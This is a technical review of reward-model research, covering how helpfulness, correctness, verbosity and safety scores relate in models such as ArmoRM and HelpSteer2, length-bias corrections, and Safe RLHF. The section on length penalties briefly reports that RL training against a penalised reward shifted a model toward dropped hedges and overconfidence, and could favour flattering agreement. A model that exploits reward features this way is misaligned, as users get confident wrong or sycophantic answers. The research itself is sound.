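Two attributes that use the same components don't necessarily share a direction, because one component can produce many different vectors. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found overlap between the most active neurons of models trained on different attributes. They trained 54 small reward models on choices of the more helpful answer, the less harmful answer, or both, and selected the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation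 in each model. The overlap between the helpful-only and harmless-only models was 50 per cent, against 30 per cent for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Some of this overlap may come from neurons that are active on any text, since both models start from the same pretrained network.

Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model. They scored the result +1 if both transplants changed the mixed model's performance in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and 0.38 for random ones, so the shared neurons evidently carried conflicting signals there. On helpfulness tasks, the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show a conflict.

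#### When the preference forms

ArmoRM's earlier depths may result from how *reward-lens* defines depth. When the final gap between two answers is small, random fluctuations in early layers can exceed half of it. The average final gap was 0.02 for correctness, 0.05 for verbosity, 0.08 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and the depths rise in the same order, from 0.64 for correctness to 0.78 for safety. The depths for correctness also varied most from pair to pair, as expected if fluctuations affected that attribute most.

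The late depths for Skywork may also be misleading, because *reward-lens* reads every layer using the final head's weights and so misses information that earlier layers hold in another direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found such information by training a separate probe for each layer of a language model. Probes at layer 2 already predicted the model's preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, but the probes' directions did not settle until about layer 26. Reading every layer with the final direction could have made the preference seem to appear much later than it did.

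#### What the comparison leaves out

For ArmoRM, *reward-lens* measures attribution and depth with the plain average of the nineteen head directions. If the heads were perpendicular and equally long, this average would have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, with each of them. The average also leaves out the gating weights and gives verbosity a positive weight, whereas the full model subtracts a length penalty. The correctness results therefore describe how pairs that test correctness affect an average score that weights the correctness head the same as every other head.

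A component's attributed contribution to the reward also fails to predict the effect of replacing its output. The study replaced each component's output on a preferred answer with its output on the rejected one and measured the change in reward. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last feed-forward block contributed the most, 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing the first feed-forward block changed the reward by 30 points. This test used one pair for each of three qualities, and the study's tests for biases such as flattery used one to three pairs each. These are too few pairs to establish how the two models differ in general.

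### Do heads line up when the grades do?

Some theory addresses the angles between heads when the network is trained together with them. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied networks that predict up to three numbers at once, using data on robot control, driving and people's ages. After long training with a small penalty on large weights, the hidden states collapsed into a flat space with as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict. The heads' geometry came to depend on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those numbers. In a reward model, the numbers would be the grades.

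They derived the relation in a simplified model that lets training choose any hidden state for each example. If $W$ has one head in each row, and $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_W$ are the penalties on hidden states and heads, the best solution satisfies

$$W W^{\top} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}}\left(\Sigma^{1/2} - \sqrt{\lambda_H \lambda_W}\; I\right)$$

as long as $\lambda_H \lambda_W$ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. For two attributes whose grades have equal variances and a correlation of $r$, a very weak penalty gives heads with a cosine of

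$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}}{r}$$

The grades for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 correlate at 0.94, which gives a cosine of 0.70 between their heads, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A correlation of 0.5, like the one between helpfulness and coherence, would give a cosine of 0.27 if the variances were equal. Heads can therefore look fairly distinct even when the grades are nearly duplicates. A stronger penalty brings the heads closer together until they coincide.

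Andriopoulos and colleagues proved that, without a penalty, two heads can be at any angle except 0 or 180 degrees and still fit the data perfectly, because the network adjusts its hidden states to match. In that case, we can't infer from the angle how similar the attributes are.

NVIDIA's five-score models fit this theory's assumptions better than ArmoRM does, because NVIDIA trained the heads and the network together. But NVIDIA made only two passes over the data, far fewer than Andriopoulos and colleagues made in their experiments, so the predicted angles are only a rough guide. The theory doesn't cover ArmoRM's heads, because the hidden states were frozen while the heads were trained.

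ArmoRM's parent was trained to predict a single number, but its hidden states clearly did not collapse completely onto a line. Fifty principal components held only about 80 per cent of the variance in ArmoRM's hidden states, and the verbosity head was right on 95 per cent of its targeted pairs. Under the theorem, a network that predicts a single number should eventually collapse this way, leaving only the score for later heads to use. The theorem assumes squared error, not a Bradley-Terry loss, but a complete collapse under either loss would make all nineteen attribute scores linear functions of one number.

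### Where the shared variance could come from

ArmoRM's heads could pick up the same variation because of what the network learned in pretraining, its later training on preferences, or the grades used to fit the heads. The auditor favoured pretraining, arguing that safety and helpfulness go together in the text Llama learned from, but called this a hypothesis.

Networks that were never trained as reward models still contain some information about preference. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of one such model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The probe picked the reply that people preferred in about 61 per cent of new pairs, and a nonlinear probe did so in 65 per cent, which is better than chance but weak.

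A reward model also keeps some of the biases of the language model it was trained from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models to words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any reward training. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. Pretraining could plausibly cause other patterns in reward scores too, but the researchers didn't measure whether it makes attributes correlate.

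Bradley-Terry training is an equally plausible cause. It trains a network to separate chosen from rejected answers along one direction, and the easiest way to widen the gap is to increase the variation in that direction. Heads with only a little weight on that direction could then become highly correlated, as in the earlier example with weights of 0.2.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, studied a network that trains a preference head and several attribute heads at once. They proved that, for any answer, the average attribute score $r_m$ and the preference score $r_s$ satisfy

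$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

with constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ that depend on the data. A high preference score therefore guarantees a certain average attribute score, although the guarantee is worth little if $\varepsilon$ is large. The proof assumes that the attribute heads, added together, don't score rejected answers higher than chosen ones on average. It therefore starts from a link between preference and attributes and cannot explain where the link originates. The result also concerns only the average, so one attribute, such as verbosity, could fall while the preference score rises.

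Zhang and colleagues provide more direct support. In their experiments, joint training on preferences made the attribute scores more accurate, so this training evidently changes hidden states in ways that attribute heads can use. It could also make the heads more alike, but greater accuracy doesn't show that.

The grades are the third possible cause. Annotators gave helpfulness and correctness nearly the same grades, so any regression that fits both well must reproduce that similarity. This explanation applies less directly to heads from different datasets, because no answer has grades from both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. But if the raters in each dataset relied on an overall impression, each set of heads would learn to predict overall quality, and the two sets would correlate on new answers.

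The datasets' different prompts may also affect the heads. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that when prompt type is correlated with the objective in training, a model can wrongly treat features of the prompt as causes of the reward. ArmoRM's safety grades all come from provocative questions, and its code grades from programming tasks. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the objective from the first network's hidden state, while training the first to prevent that prediction. Applying this to ArmoRM would require retraining its frozen network.

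### An experiment to separate the causes

A first check that takes little compute would compare ArmoRM's nineteen scores with the single score from its parent. All twenty come from the same hidden state, so one run of the network produces them. A researcher could subtract from each of the nineteen the part that the parent's score predicts, then correlate the remainders with one another. If the correlations nearly vanished, the general factor would be close to the preference score that the parent had already learned. This check would not show whether preference training created that factor or strengthened something from pretraining.

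To distinguish those possibilities, a researcher would have to change the network and the grades independently. They would fit the same attribute heads to three networks: Llama 3 8B before preference training, the same model after Bradley-Terry training, and a control trained for equally long on the same pairs with the choices randomly shuffled. The first network should be the base model, since Meta had already used preference data to train the instruction-tuned version.

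The researcher would train two sets of heads on each network. The first set would be trained on ordinary grades, where one annotator judges every attribute of an answer. The second would be trained on grades where a different annotator judges each attribute, using answers selected so that the attributes barely correlate. All the heads would then score the same new answers, several per prompt, and the researcher would compare the two sets' correlations within prompts.

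| Main cause | Effect of preference training | Effect of separate, uncorrelated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Correlations are already high before it | Correlations stay high in all three networks |
| Bradley-Terry training | Correlations rise after real choices but not after shuffled ones | Correlations stay high only after real choices |
| Correlated grades | Correlations are similar in all three networks | Correlations fall in all three networks |

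The last column is informative because heads can learn to separate two attributes only if the hidden states contain separate information about them. If uncorrelated grades still produce highly correlated scores, the network is the limitation. Repeating the experiment on Gemma, as Christian and colleagues did for values, would show how much the result depends on the pretrained model.

The comparison would be fair only if the heads were about equally accurate in each network. Preference training may make quality easier to predict from hidden states, and inaccurate heads can correlate just because they rely on the same surface features. The researcher should therefore also test every head on targeted pairs. If preference training raised both the correlations and the heads' accuracy on those pairs, the higher correlations would not mean that the attributes had become harder to tell apart.

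## Is length separate from quality?

Reward models can separate an answer's length from its correctness, at least on arithmetic problems, where researchers can change one without changing the other. ArmoRM's method for removing the influence of length is less reliable, because it guarantees zero correlation with length on only one dataset.

Human annotators' quality ratings have hardly any link to length. NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues report that helpfulness in HelpSteer2 correlates at 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with the answer's character count. But the ArmoRM paper describes most of its objectives as highly correlated with the verbosity score and calls this a strong bias, though it gives no figures.

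Part of the gap may come from the training data. ArmoRM's verbosity head was trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, where verbosity and helpfulness correlated at 0.26, but random grading errors lower the measured correlation. Assuming unrelated errors, the true correlation would be about 0.39 if the annotators were as consistent as the final ones in HelpSteer2, or 0.64 if they were only as consistent as those in HelpSteer2's first collection.

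The relationship between length and quality also depends on which answers are scored. The builders calibrated their correction on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models of very different ability. If the weaker models also write shorter answers, length and quality will rise together.

Verbosity also differs slightly from length. In its description of the Nemotron-4 340B reward model, NVIDIA defines verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for. A thousand words may be moderate for an essay but excessive for a yes-or-no question. With a penalty on verbosity, long answers could therefore still score well when the prompt needs them, provided the verbosity head has learned this distinction.

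### How ArmoRM subtracts verbosity

ArmoRM's gating weights can't be negative, so if every score rises with verbosity, any weighted sum of them will too. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues adjust each score $r_i$ before combining them, using the score $r_v$ from the HelpSteer verbosity head:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_v$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score has a rank correlation of zero with $r_v$ on UltraFeedback.

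The calculation is easier to follow with ordinary correlation. Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at $\rho$. The covariance of the adjusted score with verbosity is then $\rho - \lambda_i$, which is zero when $\lambda_i = \rho$. The variance that remains is

$$1 - 2\lambda_i\rho + \lambda_i^2 = 1 - \rho^2$$

If $r_i$ and $r_v$ have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.6, $\lambda_i$ is 0.6 and 64 per cent of the variance in $r_i$ remains. If their standard deviations differ, $\lambda_i$ is $\rho$ times the standard deviation of $r_i$ divided by that of $r_v$. Rank correlation has no such formula because subtracting verbosity changes the ranks, so $\lambda_i$ has to be found by numerical search.

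The adjustment can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose one answer is 1 standard deviation above average on both helpfulness and verbosity, while another is 0.7 standard deviations above average on helpfulness and average on verbosity. After the adjustment, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.7.

If $g_i$ are the gating weights, the final reward is

$$R = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big) r_v$$

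The size of the penalty therefore changes from prompt to prompt along with the gating weights. A diagram in the conference paper by Wang and colleagues illustrates the result with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness, 0.6 on correctness and −0.2 on verbosity. These numbers are only a sketch, since real gating weights add up to 1. If an objective correlated negatively with verbosity, its $\lambda_i$ would be negative, and the correction would add verbosity to it.

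Applying the formula to the verbosity score itself leaves $(1-\lambda) r_v$, which still correlates perfectly with verbosity unless $\lambda$ is 1, when it is zero for every answer. If the released model's transformation matrix follows the formula throughout, verbosity is no longer an objective and acts only as a penalty on the other eighteen scores. Any gating weight on it would only reduce the weights on the others. This is an inference from the formula, because the paper doesn't list the values of $\lambda_i$ or say whether verbosity is an exception.

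### What a correlation of zero leaves behind

The correction doesn't change how each score ranks equally verbose answers, which is an advantage. When answers differ in verbosity, its effect depends on how well UltraFeedback represents them.

If the variances are still 1, a score corrected with a $\lambda_i$ of 0.6 correlates with verbosity at −0.48 on a dataset where the uncorrected correlation is only 0.06, as in the HelpSteer2 grades. The correction was meant to make the score neutral, but here it penalises detail heavily. On a dataset where the uncorrected correlation is 0.9, the corrected score still correlates with verbosity at 0.57.

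*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a different correction, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025. This correction estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. Fein and colleagues applied it to five reward models, each scoring 64 answers to every prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Across all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now favoured shorter answers. ArmoRM's builders also chose their penalties from a correlation over a whole dataset, so its scores could have the same problem.

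A correlation can also be zero when the relationship is curved. Suppose helpfulness is 1 for answers of middling verbosity and 0 for equal numbers of very terse and very wordy ones. Verbosity then determines helpfulness completely, but their correlation is zero, so the correction does nothing. Such a pattern is plausible. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a language model to aim for chosen attribute grades and got better answers when they set complexity and verbosity to 2 than when they set them to 4, the top of the scale.

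Useful detail is harder to protect. Let an answer contain useful detail $d$ and padding $p$, uncorrelated and each with a variance of 1, and let its verbosity be $(d+p)/\sqrt{2}$. A perfect quality score would equal $d$ and ignore padding. It would still correlate with verbosity at 0.71, so the correction would turn it into

$$d - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{d+p}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{d-p}{2}$$

The original score had no bias, and the correction reduced its correlation with true quality from 1 to 0.71. The new score penalises padding as strongly as it rewards detail. A correlation with verbosity doesn't show whether a model rewards padding or thoroughness, and the correction is the same in both cases.

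How often this happens in ArmoRM is unknown, because Wang and colleagues published no comparison of the model with and without the penalty.

### Does predicting verbosity protect the other scores?

NVIDIA had its model predict verbosity but gave that prediction no weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues argued that predicting verbosity helps a model distinguish length from quality, and offered this as one reason for their high RewardBench results. They did not test this by training a version without the verbosity head.

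The HelpSteer2 paper's other results show that a verbosity head is not enough to produce a high score on RewardBench. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on the benchmark's four main categories after training on HelpSteer2, but only 66.1 after training on the first HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes, including verbosity. It scored 73.9 after training on HH-RLHF, which has only choices between answers. Better data is a more likely cause of the 88.8 than the verbosity head.

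More encouragingly, NVIDIA's language model did not write longer answers after training against the reward model. Its answers averaged 1,514 characters before that training, 1,497 after reinforcement learning and 1,492 after a second method that learns from the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest. But the reinforcement learning lasted only 64 steps. HelpSteer2's helpfulness grades also barely depend on length, so a model trained on helpfulness alone might have done just as well.

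Predicting verbosity could help indirectly, by training the network to represent verbosity in a separate direction. The helpfulness head could then give that direction little weight. Whether it does so depends on the helpfulness grades, since NVIDIA's loss does not penalise a helpfulness score for following length. An earlier method, *ODIN* (2024), did include such a penalty. ArmoRM's verbosity head is 95 per cent accurate on targeted pairs, which shows that the hidden state contains information about verbosity, but not that the other heads' scores are unaffected by it.

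### Removing a length direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues intervened directly on the hidden state. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve each problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 100 times, and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be longer (477 words on average) without changing the answer.

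To find a length direction $p$, the researchers subtracted the average final hidden state of the short correct solutions from that of the long ones and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For a linear head with weights $w$, this changes the score to

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

Like ArmoRM's correction, the intervention therefore subtracts a multiple of another linear score from the original score. However, $p$ comes from pairs with the same correct answer rather than from verbosity grades, and the multiple depends on the angle between $w$ and $p$ rather than on a correlation.

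The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, in per cent.

| Reward model | Short correct, before | Short correct, after | Long correct, before | Long correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
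| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The old DeBERTa model was accurate only when the correct solution was also the longer one. With the length direction removed, its accuracy was slightly below chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Removing the direction recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of them and changed their accuracy on short solutions by less than one percentage point. In those three models, length and correctness are largely separable.

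Most of the information about length also lay along one direction. A linear classifier ranked a long solution above a short one with a probability between 0.84 and 1.00. After the researchers removed the direction that the classifier used and trained a new one, the probability fell to between 0.51 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The 0.77 came from the smallest Skywork model, which seems to store length in several directions.

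The intervention had little effect on general accuracy. The five models' average on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points and the two 8B Skywork models lost nothing. So these models mostly don't rely on the length direction to identify better answers.

But removing a length direction sometimes made rewards more correlated with length. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose for the other four models, most for the AllenAI model, from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues expected this, because the newer models had been penalising long answers and the intervention restored some of the reward those answers had lost. The AllenAI model penalised length when correctness was fixed, yet gave longer answers higher rewards across a mixed benchmark, perhaps because the better answers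 there were often longer. Reducing that correlation to zero would have worsened the model's bias against long answers on arithmetic.

The researchers also tested whether the intervention improves the answers a reward model selects. A small Llama model generated 64 solutions to each of 807 new GSM8K problems, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. None of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points.

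For AlpacaEval, they built new length directions from the longest and shortest answers to its prompts instead of reusing the one from arithmetic. After an adjustment for length, the answers picked by four corrected models beat those picked by their uncorrected versions in 51 to 54 per cent of comparisons. The AllenAI model's picks won only 46 per cent. Length is therefore harder to separate from quality on open questions, where a good answer needs the right amount of detail.

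### What a length penalty does during training

A correction that works on existing answers can fail once a language model trains against it, because the model starts writing different answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs each.

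With the strongest penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were correct. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

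Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the training from length to confidence. Hedges add words, so penalizing length encourages the model to drop them. The loss of accuracy may also have a simpler cause, since a shorter response leaves less room to work out the answer first. Under either explanation, the penalty removed something useful as well as reducing length.

If length is penalised, training could exploit other features as well. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words copied from the question as possible biases alongside length. Flattery is another feature that training could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies siding with the person were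 about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although their training runs showed no significant increase in it.

They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can rule out such failures, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting language models. Every measurement on the test answers is identical across the four cases, yet training against the corrected reward improves true quality in two of them and not in the other two. A zero correlation on UltraFeedback and the RewardBench score are both measurements of this kind. The RewardBench score is the only test of the complete ArmoRM that its builders reported.

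## Are safety and honesty separate from helpfulness?

Safety is the hardest attribute to fit into a single quality factor, because its relation to helpfulness depends on the request. The best answer to a question about a blocked drain is both helpful and safe. When someone asks how to shoplift, doing what they ask is harmful, and the safe answer is a refusal. UltraFeedback's grades for honesty and helpfulness, by contrast, overlap by design, because both scales reward correct answers.

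### How the request changes the correlation

The made-up grades below run from 0 to 4. Helpfulness here means how fully the answer does what the user asked.

| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a blocked drain | Full instructions with warnings | 4 | 4 |
| Clear a blocked drain | Short but sound advice | 3 | 4 |
| Clear a blocked drain | Vague advice, no warnings | 2 | 3 |
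| Clear a blocked drain | Useless advice that risks toxic fumes | 0 | 0 |
| Shoplift without getting caught | Bare refusal | 0 | 4 |
| Shoplift without getting caught | Refusal that explains the legal risk | 1 | 4 |
| Shoplift without getting caught | A few vague tips | 2 | 1 |
| Shoplift without getting caught | Detailed plan | 4 | 0 |

Helpfulness and safety correlate at 0.95 among the drain answers and at −0.92 among the shoplifting answers. Across all eight answers, the correlation is exactly zero. In a dataset with three drain questions for every shoplifting question, the correlation would be 0.46. An analyst could mistake that for a moderate general factor.

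A one-factor model with fixed loadings can't produce this pattern. In such a model, the correlation between two attributes equals the product of their loadings, so it can't be positive on one kind of request and negative on another. Range restriction can shrink a correlation in this model but can't reverse it. Fitting the table would require a second factor or loadings that change with the prompt.

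Even on ordinary requests, safety is more closely related to some qualities than to others. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports ratings of 11,892 answers by six models in two languages. Safety had a rank correlation of 0.63 with practicality, 0.27 with completeness and only 0.10 with correctness. The correlation with correctness may be low because an answer can identify the right fault but omit the warning to unplug the device. These correlations are pooled, so the correlations among answers to the same question may differ. Still, the pooled results suggest that the near-zero safety loading Feuer and colleagues found in AI judgements doesn't necessarily mean that safety is unrelated to other qualities.

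### Datasets that rate the two separately

In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had annotators first label each answer as safe or unsafe, then rank the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their definition of helpfulness covers quality, clarity and relevance but not harm, so a thorough guide to making an illegal drug counts as both helpful and extremely harmful.

The annotators saw the safety labels while ranking, and a rule put every safe answer above every unsafe one for harmlessness. In the larger version of the dataset, they agreed on 82 per cent of safety labels but on only 62 per cent of helpfulness preferences and 61 per cent of harmlessness preferences. The rankings are therefore noisy, which would weaken any correlation between them.

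The main text of the BeaverTails paper gives no correlation coefficient for the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings, but Ji and colleagues describe the scores of a model trained on the helpfulness rankings as not significantly correlated with the safety label. Noise is unlikely to fully explain this, because the model predicted 78 per cent of new helpfulness preferences correctly. A second model, trained on harmlessness, matched 96 per cent of the safety labels.

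A correlation near zero could still hide opposite trends, as in the made-up table. BeaverTails consists of provocative questions, but some have answers that are both useful and harmless. One question is how to get rid of homeless people, and Alpaca-7B suggested affordable housing and mental health care. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) ran a classifier over the harmless BeaverTails answers and found that 19 per cent were unhelpful. If the classifier is roughly right, most safe answers in the dataset are not empty refusals.

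*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended this design to 265,000 question-answer pairs, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. People and AI models labelled the pairs together. The dataset also has 166,800 answer comparisons, each with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness and a single preference that weighs the two against each other. Because the dataset is public, anyone could count how often the two separate preferences favour different answers. That count would be more informative within each type of prompt than a pooled correlation.

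Most of the harm categories are weakly or negatively correlated with each other. The highest correlation that Ji and colleagues single out is 0.55, between economic crime and white-collar crime. These low correlations are poor evidence that there are 19 kinds of safety. A question about drugs is seldom also about animal abuse, so differences in topic alone would keep most of the correlations low.

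### Separate models for reward and cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, made the best-known case for separating harmlessness from helpfulness. They argued that annotators asked for one overall preference must resolve conflicts between the two, and do so inconsistently. So they trained a reward model $R$ on helpfulness preferences, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and a separate cost model $C$ on harmlessness preferences.

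The cost model learns which of two answers is more harmful and also whether each one is harmful at all. Let $y_1$ be the more harmful answer and $y_2$ the less harmful one. With $s = 1$ for an answer labelled harmful, $s = -1$ for one labelled harmless, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss on one pair is

$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

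Suppose $y_1$ is harmful and $y_2$ is harmless. Costs of 2 and 1 rank them correctly, but the loss is 1.75 because the harmless answer has a positive cost. Changing that answer's cost to −1 reduces the loss to 0.49. Zero therefore marks the boundary between harmless and harmful, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry score has no meaningful zero.

The language model then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit:

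$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, and raising $d$ makes the limit stricter. In practice, training maximises $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ grows when the average cost is too high and shrinks when it is low enough. The two scores therefore form one weighted sum at any given moment, but they have to remain separate because $\lambda$ keeps changing. If cost were just helpfulness with the sign reversed, maximising helpfulness would already minimise cost, and changing $\lambda$ would not change the ranking of responses.

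The BeaverTails experiments compared this method with training on preferences that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers against those of the original Alpaca-7B. The model trained on separate preferences won 86 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 83 per cent on harmlessness, while the model trained on mixed preferences won 65 and 69 per cent.

Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF with three versions of Alpaca. On average, training on separate preferences rather than a single one raised the win rate from 83 to 88 per cent on helpfulness and from 87 to 91 per cent on harmlessness. The advantage was much smaller than in the earlier comparison, and training on a single preference also made the models a good deal safer. In both comparisons, only the separate-preference models had the adjustable multiplier, so the results support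 the whole method but don't isolate the benefit of rating the attributes separately.

Later work has kept the separation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on the same pair of models and criticises Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third for humour in one experiment. Researchers evidently still find the distinction useful, although using two models doesn't show how far their scores diverge.

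### Safe choices from a model without a safety score

The strongest evidence that safety is not separate from helpfulness comes from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models, which did very well on RewardBench's safety category even though they do not output a safety score. The table shows the percentage of pairs in that category on which each model scored the better answer higher, as reported by Wang and colleagues.

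| Training data | Base model | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 70B | 92.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Nemotron-4 340B | 91.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 70B | 81.2 |
| Open Assistant | Llama 3 70B | 76.0 |
| HelpSteer | Llama 3 70B | 56.8 |

ArmoRM, which has a safety head, scored 92.2. Wang and colleagues had not expected their HelpSteer2 models to do so well, and suggest "an implicit association between helpful responses and general safety". HelpSteer2's annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, but this label is not one of the five attributes the models learned to predict.

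An example in the annotation guidelines shows this association for an ordinary request. A user asks how to treat eczema, and one answer blames a tainted body and soul. That answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, and it fails on safety.

Harmful requests are harder to explain. The guidelines give an answer 0 for correctness if it doesn't attempt the task at all, so a strict annotator would give a refusal very low grades. A model that learned this rule should score the harmful answer higher. Perhaps the annotators ignored the rule and graded a refusal as the response a good assistant should give. If they had graded the four shoplifting answers in the made-up table 3, 4, 1 and 0 for helpfulness on that basis, helpfulness and safety would correlate at 0.97 instead of −0.92. Whether safety is separate from helpfulness therefore depends partly on how annotators interpret helpfulness.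 BeaverTails excludes harm from the definition, while HelpSteer2 also describes helpfulness as an overall quality rating.

The last row of the table shows that the association doesn't always appear. After training on the first HelpSteer, the same base model did barely better than guessing. That dataset's prompts were business tasks such as summarising documents, whereas most HelpSteer2 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. HelpSteer2 probably contains more requests that call for a judgement about safety, and its grades are more reliable.

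The weights may have helped as well. Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights to use on RewardBench. For the Llama model, they added complexity, with a weight of 0.55, and verbosity, with a weight of −0.4, to the weighted sum they used in training. A refusal that is two points less verbose and one point less complex than a harmful answer gains 0.25 from these two weights, a small advantage unrelated to safety.

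High accuracy on this category shows that the combined score usually favours the right choice between refusing and answering. A model that always favoured refusals would misjudge the pairs in which a harmless question sounds alarming. But the test can't show that safety and helpfulness are one quantity, because it checks only which of two responses gets the higher final score. Most pairs also compare a refusal with an answer that complies, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can distinguish a slightly harmful answer from a very harmful one.

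#### Evidence from ArmoRM's safety head

*Helpful or Safe?* tested ArmoRM's safety head on 500 pairs from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM's combined reward favoured the answer with the better UltraFeedback rating in 74.6 per cent of pairs, but the safety head did so in only 45.2 per cent. If the score differences are normally distributed, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.70 and −0.15 with the quality difference behind the ratings. (The audit *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* also has results for a "safety" head, but it is unclear which of ArmoRM's outputs that is.)

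*Helpful or Safe?* interprets the result as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety in UltraFeedback's ratings. But the safety head may instead be unreliable on UltraFeedback's answers. It was trained on answers to provocative questions, and those answers averaged 61 words, while UltraFeedback's average 305 tokens, or very roughly 230 words. Cui and colleagues also didn't deliberately include safety-related conversations in UltraFeedback. The safety head clearly doesn't duplicate the overall score, but their disagreement may have little to do with how dangerous the answers are.

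#### Does training for helpfulness make models safer?

If helpfulness and safety were one quality, training a language model to be more helpful should also make it safer. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained three models for safety and then for helpfulness. The models kept 94 per cent of their safety gains, or 90 per cent when the helpfulness training was stronger. Helpfulness training made them slightly less safe, but far less so than if the two goals had been opposites.

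*Where do LLM values come from* reports a similar decline in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose training stages are public. Two stages of training on example answers made the model safer, partly by making it refuse more often, but a later stage of training on preferences made it less safe. These results concern language models' behaviour, not reward models' scores, but they fit two partly independent attributes better than one.

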